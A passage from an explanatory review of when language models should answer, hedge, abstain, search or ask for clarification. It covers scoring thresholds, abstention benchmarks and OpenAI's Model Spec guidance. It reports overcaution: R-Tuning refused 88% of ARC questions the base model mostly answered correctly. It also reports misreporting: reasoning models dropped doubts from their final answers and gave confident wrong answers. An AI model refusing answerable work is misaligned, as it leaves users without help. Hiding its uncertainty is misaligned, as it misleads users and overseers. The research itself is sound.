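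Grading errors may account for part of the loss. Applying the reviewer's corrections raised the payoff to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. Most responses had no human review, so the true payoff could be positive or negative. Refitting the formula on a few hundred graded NQ-Open questions would probably help, but a developer can do this only after learning what kind of questions users ask.

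Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and tested it on NQ. With a penalty of 1, the model scored −8.4 per 100 questions with ordinary labels and −8.5 with their full method. The untrained model scored −7.5 with a prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know".

Training on NQ and testing on other datasets went better. The table rescores Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a penalty of 1, with scores given per 100 questions. BioASQ covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

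| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −17 | 45 | 12 | 64 |
| R-Tuning | 6 | 47 | 21 | 8 |
| Three-way reward | 23 | 55 | 35 | 62 |
| KARL | 26 | 59 | 48 | 69 |

KARL improved on the prompt in every column, so a model can learn something about abstaining that is useful beyond its training questions. NQ was the hardest of these tests for the original model, which answered 39% of its questions correctly, compared with 56% to 82% on the other tests. A model that learns caution on hard questions loses some right answers on easier ones. Training on easy questions is riskier, because the model learns a confidence that produces wrong answers on harder ones, and the penalty can quickly turn its score negative. A developer should therefore test on questions harder than those used in training.

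R-Tuning failed in the opposite way on ARC-Challenge, where the trained model abstained on 88% of the questions even though the original model had answered 82% correctly. This version of R-Tuning replaced the answers to uncertain training questions with "I don't know", and the change to multiple choice may have been enough to make the model refuse.

A refusal rate alone would have hidden such a failure. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. They tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions that contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. Their models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, but a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

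Researchers can check what a model has learned by removing the information it is supposed to use. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about a robot's surroundings from images, and to abstain when the images don't contain the answer. The trained models scored well on abstention, but their scores barely changed when the researchers swapped the images at random or removed them. A simple classifier that saw only the text did about as well. The models had learned which wordings tended to go with abstention in the training data.

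### Questions that have no right answer

So far, every question in this section that a model failed to answer had an answer that a better-informed model could give. Users also ask questions that nobody can answer as they stand. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, along with others that models should answer. They sort them into six groups:

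- Unknown answer: nobody has established the answer, and more detail wouldn't help.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on a person's views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the question depends on facts that the user has left out.
- Underspecified intent: it isn't clear what the user is asking for.

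For example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for a dog and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't mentioned. Abstention here includes asking for the weight, stating a caveat or answering only part of the question.

The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It varied from nearly 100% on one dataset of unknown facts to nearly 0% on a medical dataset with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same average rate. A language model judged whether each response abstained and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models are unreliable.

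Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates. When one of the models, s1.1, could write more reasoning before answering, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out.

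Published checkpoints of another model, Tülu 3, show more directly which training stage was responsible. Abstention generally improved when the model learned from example answers and from people's preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This is consistent with *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao), which measured a loss of refusals in small models trained on mathematics problems.

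The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer open models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on samples from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, a set of mathematics problems with one necessary fact removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, every reasoning model did better at answering than at abstaining, and the difference was larger than in the ordinary versions of the same models. These pairs may differ in more than their reasoning training, so the cause is less certain than in the Tülu comparison.

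Tsvilodub and colleagues also analysed 83 people's responses to 24 of the questions. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models and took about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable questions, although they needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

The researchers then trained several models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward counted the final result and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller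 on questions from other benchmarks.

A reward based on right and wrong answers can cover some of these questions if a developer adds them to the training data and marks every definite answer wrong. The probability of being right is then 0, and the penalised score favours abstaining. But someone must first know that the question has no answer. Checking samples against a reference can't establish this. Agreement among a model's answers can't either, because a model that always assumes the dog weighs 10 kg will say 50 mg every time.

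Some of the six groups don't fit the scheme even with good labels. An old reference will mark an outdated answer as right, so the model learns to be confident in it. On a subjective question, p depends on who grades the answer. The best response to a false premise is usually to correct it, which a matching program may count as an error. In the prednisone case, a useful assistant would ask for the dog's weight or explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram. A three-way reward that counts either reply as an abstention scores it 0, the same as a bare "I don't know", so the model has no reason to learn the more helpful response.

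## Who sets the threshold, and what should the user see?

Someone has to choose the threshold t even when the confidence estimate is good, and the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right about what an abbreviation stands for, and the same chance of being right about how many people a lift can carry. If a wrong answer about the abbreviation loses a quarter of a point, t is 0.2 and answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.625 points on average. If a wrong answer about the lift loses 99 points, t is 0.99 and answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 99 = −29 points on average. The system should answer the first question and decline the second, but with a single threshold it would answer both or decline both, because its confidence is the same.

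Different wrong answers to the same question may need different penalties. An answer that understates a lift's load limit makes someone wait for the next lift, but one that overstates it can lead to injuries.

### Fixed, chosen or inferred

A fixed threshold makes models easy to compare. For example, the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues think 50% is arguably better than the 0% implied by plain accuracy, but unsuitable for some questions. The net score is only a way of reporting results, and Claude may follow a different threshold in conversation.

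The operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model, usually knows more about the stakes. A lift manufacturer could set t at 0.99 for its support service, and a quiz app could set it at 0. But a single threshold may not suit a hospital's assistant, which will receive questions about both abbreviations and drug doses. The operator also has a reason to set the threshold too low if wrong answers harm the user but the operator loses customers when the system declines to answer.

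Users often know best how much a mistake would harm them, but they rarely state a threshold, and many would find it hard to choose one. A threshold of 0.9 means that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, and few people work out that ratio before asking a question. Stating a threshold in the prompt also has limited effect on models that haven't been trained to follow it, as the SimpleQA experiment with four leading models showed.

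Finally, the model could infer the stakes from the conversation. This requires no settings, but it adds a second estimate, which can be wrong even when the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the model correctly puts its chance of being right at 85% and assumes a penalty of 3, so it answers. If the true penalty is 9, the expected score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points, and the model should have abstained.

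### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI (2025) relied mainly on inference in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It ranked five outcomes from best to worst, where a hedged answer is one qualified by words like "I think":

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

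The ranking doesn't determine a threshold. Penalties of 0.1 and 100 for a confident wrong answer are both consistent with it, but when the choice is between a confident answer and no answer, the first gives a threshold t of 9% and the second gives 99%. Kalai and colleagues cite a shorter form of the December 2025 version and call it a "vague ranking".

OpenAI left the rest to the model's judgement. The rule of thumb was to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The model was to be more cautious when a wrong answer could lead to large financial losses or physical harm.

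Some of the examples involve MD5 hashes, which are fixed-length codes that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash breaks the guidelines even if the model hedges, and is worse if it doesn't.

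Another example is a hard competition problem. If a model describes its failed attempts and admits that it couldn't find the answer, OpenAI considers this only a minor fault. If the model just replies "This question is too hard for me", OpenAI classes the response as a violation, the same label it gives a confident wrong solution. A three-way reward would give both admissions 0 points.

OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026) and reorganising the whole text around five values in late October (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under the new version, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). But Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de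 ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, so the five-step ranking is best read as the company's position in 2025. The general order has probably survived, since Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

Infobae describes the current rules this way: OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Thresholds could follow the same order. A developer could set a minimum threshold for its subject, a user could raise it, and the model would infer the stakes only when neither had given an instruction.

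It is hard to tell how well models follow the guidance on uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The conversations cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point, so the test provides little evidence about any one of them. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses, including its own.

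### Should the system hedge or withhold?

Yona and colleagues argue that a system should often give a doubtful answer and say that it is doubtful. If a system abstains on 100 questions where its answers each have a 60% chance of being right, it avoids about 40 errors but also discards about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the user that each one may be wrong. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge becomes "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They suggest that patients trust a good doctor in a similar way, because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess.

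Changing the definition doesn't make any answer more accurate. The benefit depends on what users do with hedged answers. Suppose that a hedge leads the user to check the answer, that the check always reveals whether it is right, and that checking costs the user k points of effort. A right answer is then worth 1 − k and a wrong one −k, so:

expected value of a hedged answer = p(1 − k) − (1 − p)k = p − k

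Hedging is better than abstaining when p exceeds k. A plain answer is worth p − (1 − p)L, so it is better than hedging when p exceeds 1 − k/L. If the penalty L is 3 and the deduction for checking, k, is 0.4, the system should abstain when p is below 40%, hedge when p is between 40% and about 87%, and answer plainly above that. If k exceeds t, hedging is never the best choice.

In the worked example, with its 50 easier and 50 harder questions, the same penalty and checking cost give these scores:

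| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | −80 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Hedge everything | 15 |
| Answer the first 50 plainly and abstain on the rest | 30 |

Hedging therefore helps even a model that reports 55% confidence on every question. Without hedging, its best option was to abstain. With hedging, it can score 15, which supports the claim that hedging preserves usefulness. But this is only half of what a model can score if it can tell the groups apart, because the user has to check 100 answers to find 55 right ones.

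Yona and colleagues warn against this uniform hedging. If a model hedges every answer equally, its hedges can match its overall error rate without helping the user judge a particular answer. They propose "faithful uncertainty", in which the strength of each hedge reflects how unsure the model is about that answer. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might give a conflicting one. A developer can test this without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether the model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its repeated answers.

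However, a model can express its uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong. If it repeats a myth every time it is asked, faithful uncertainty requires it to state the myth confidently. Training may also teach a model only to sound uncertain. For instance, it might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of what it knows about that name.

Yona and colleagues make a stronger case for the drawbacks of abstaining than for the benefits of hedging. Their simulation shows how many correct answers a cautious system would withhold. They also cite evidence that leading models tend to sound sure even when their answers vary, and some early successes in training models to hedge more faithfully. But their position paper doesn't test whether people make better decisions with hedged answers than with none.

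The calculation above also assumes that every user heeds the hedge, but some may not. With the same figures, a hedged answer that has a 55% chance of being right is worth 0.15 points to a user who checks it and −0.8 to one who treats it as certain. Hedging is then better than abstaining only if fewer than about 16% of users ignore the hedge. If the penalty is 99, as for the lift, the limit falls to about one user in 300. A system should therefore withhold answers more readily when acting on them could do serious harm.

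In its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told its models to express doubt in everyday language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. "I think" is easy to read, but it could describe an answer with a 50% chance of being right or one with an 85% chance. A user who needs at least 80% can't tell whether the answer qualifies, so an operator that wants users to apply their own thresholds has to show them numbers.

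### Answers with many claims

A biography or a list of side effects contains many claims, and some may be much more doubtful than others. If an answer has 10 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 10 are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 such claims, it is about 36%. To be 95% sure of all 10, the system would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

With a penalty of 3, a system that judges the whole answer would withhold it, because 60% is below the threshold of 75%. Yet on average 9.5 of the ten claims are right. Scored separately, each claim is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, and the whole answer is worth 8. The better scoring method depends on how people use the answer. Someone reading a biography benefits from each true statement, but someone following ten steps to repair a brake needs every step to be right.

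Claims are often not independent. If a model has confused two people with the same name, most of what it writes about one of them may be wrong. In the extreme case, all ten claims are right or all ten are wrong, and the chance that they are all right is 95%, compared with 60% if they were independent.

A system can do better if it knows which claims are doubtful. Suppose nine claims are each 98% likely to be right and the tenth is 72% likely. The chance that all ten are right is again 60%, but the chance that the other nine are all right is 83%. The system could leave out the tenth claim or flag it, as Wu and colleagues trained a model to do for mathematical solutions. Yona and colleagues also favour flagging a particular date or line of code, though their main analysis covers only short factual questions.

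### Searching and asking

A model with a search tool can look up an answer instead of abstaining. Suppose that a search gives the system a 95% chance of being right, and that we deduct 0.3 points for the time and computation it takes. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, searching and then answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. Answering from memory is better only when p, the model's chance of being right without searching, is above 87.5%.

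In the worked example, the best policy is now to answer the first 50 questions from memory and search for the other 50, which scores 55. Searching for all 100 scores 50, and a model can do that without knowing which questions are hard. Telling the two groups apart therefore adds only 5 points when the model can search, compared with 30 when it had to choose between a plain answer and an abstention.

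Yona and colleagues argue the opposite, that tools make it more important for a model to know its own uncertainty. The figures above suggest that this is wrong when search is reliable and takes little time or computation. Their argument is more convincing when search is unreliable. If the results leave the system with only a 70% chance of being right, searching and then answering loses 0.5 points on average, so the system needs to recognise poor results and abstain. It also has to decide what to believe when a web page contradicts what it learned in training.

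Current search agents seem to be poor at these decisions. Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that agents search more than they need to. A test that grades only the final answer won't reveal this, because good search results can make up for poor judgement. Yona and colleagues recommend also penalising an agent for looking up facts it already knows, or for trusting a source that conflicts with what it knows, even if its final answer is right.

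When the missing information is something only the user knows, the system can ask. The cost is then mainly the user's time. In its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told models to weigh that cost against the cost of a wrong assumption:

- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others, because the user can easily correct it.
- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. Three well-known teams have that name, so the model should ask which one the user means, unless it already knows which team the user supports.
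- A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name on the label. Both "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen count as violations.

Asking the user matters more when an agent can act as well as answer. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that sends a text meant for the user's spouse to an ex. A model can correct a wrong answer in its next message, but it can't take back the text, so it should have much higher confidence before acting or ask the user to confirm. To ask for missing information, a model must first detect that it is missing, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models often answer questions with missing information anyway.

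### Would users accept it, and what would it cost?

In The Conversation in September 2025, Wei Xing objected that users would leave an assistant that often declined to answer, and that estimating uncertainty requires extra computation.

The first objection depends on how often the assistant would decline to answer. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which are difficult and factual. That rate would be intolerable in everyday use, but if one in ten of a user's requests were that hard and the model answered the rest, it would decline about 6% of the time. It would decline even less often if it sometimes hedged, searched or asked the user a question instead.

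People may still prefer a confident assistant. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that constant hedging can look like incompetence, and that this preference may partly explain why models trained on human feedback sound so decisive. They reply that creative work doesn't need hedges and that a system can confine them to the doubtful part of a long answer. This would make hedges less annoying, but it doesn't show that users would stay. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini shows only that one company was willing to risk losing them.

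A direct test would randomly assign users to assistants with different thresholds, then compare how many keep using them and how often they act on false answers. The result would also matter for benchmark reform. If people prefer confident answers when they compare responses, training on their preferences will encourage bluffing even if every public test penalises errors.

The objection about computation applies mainly to methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy and the consistency check. A model trained to state its confidence can do so in a few extra tokens. Good confidence estimates can also save computation, as in the search example, where they halve the number of searches.

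An operator could also reserve the more demanding checks for questions where a mistake would do serious harm. Using a three-call consistency check on 5% of questions and a single model call on the rest would raise the total number of calls by only 10%.
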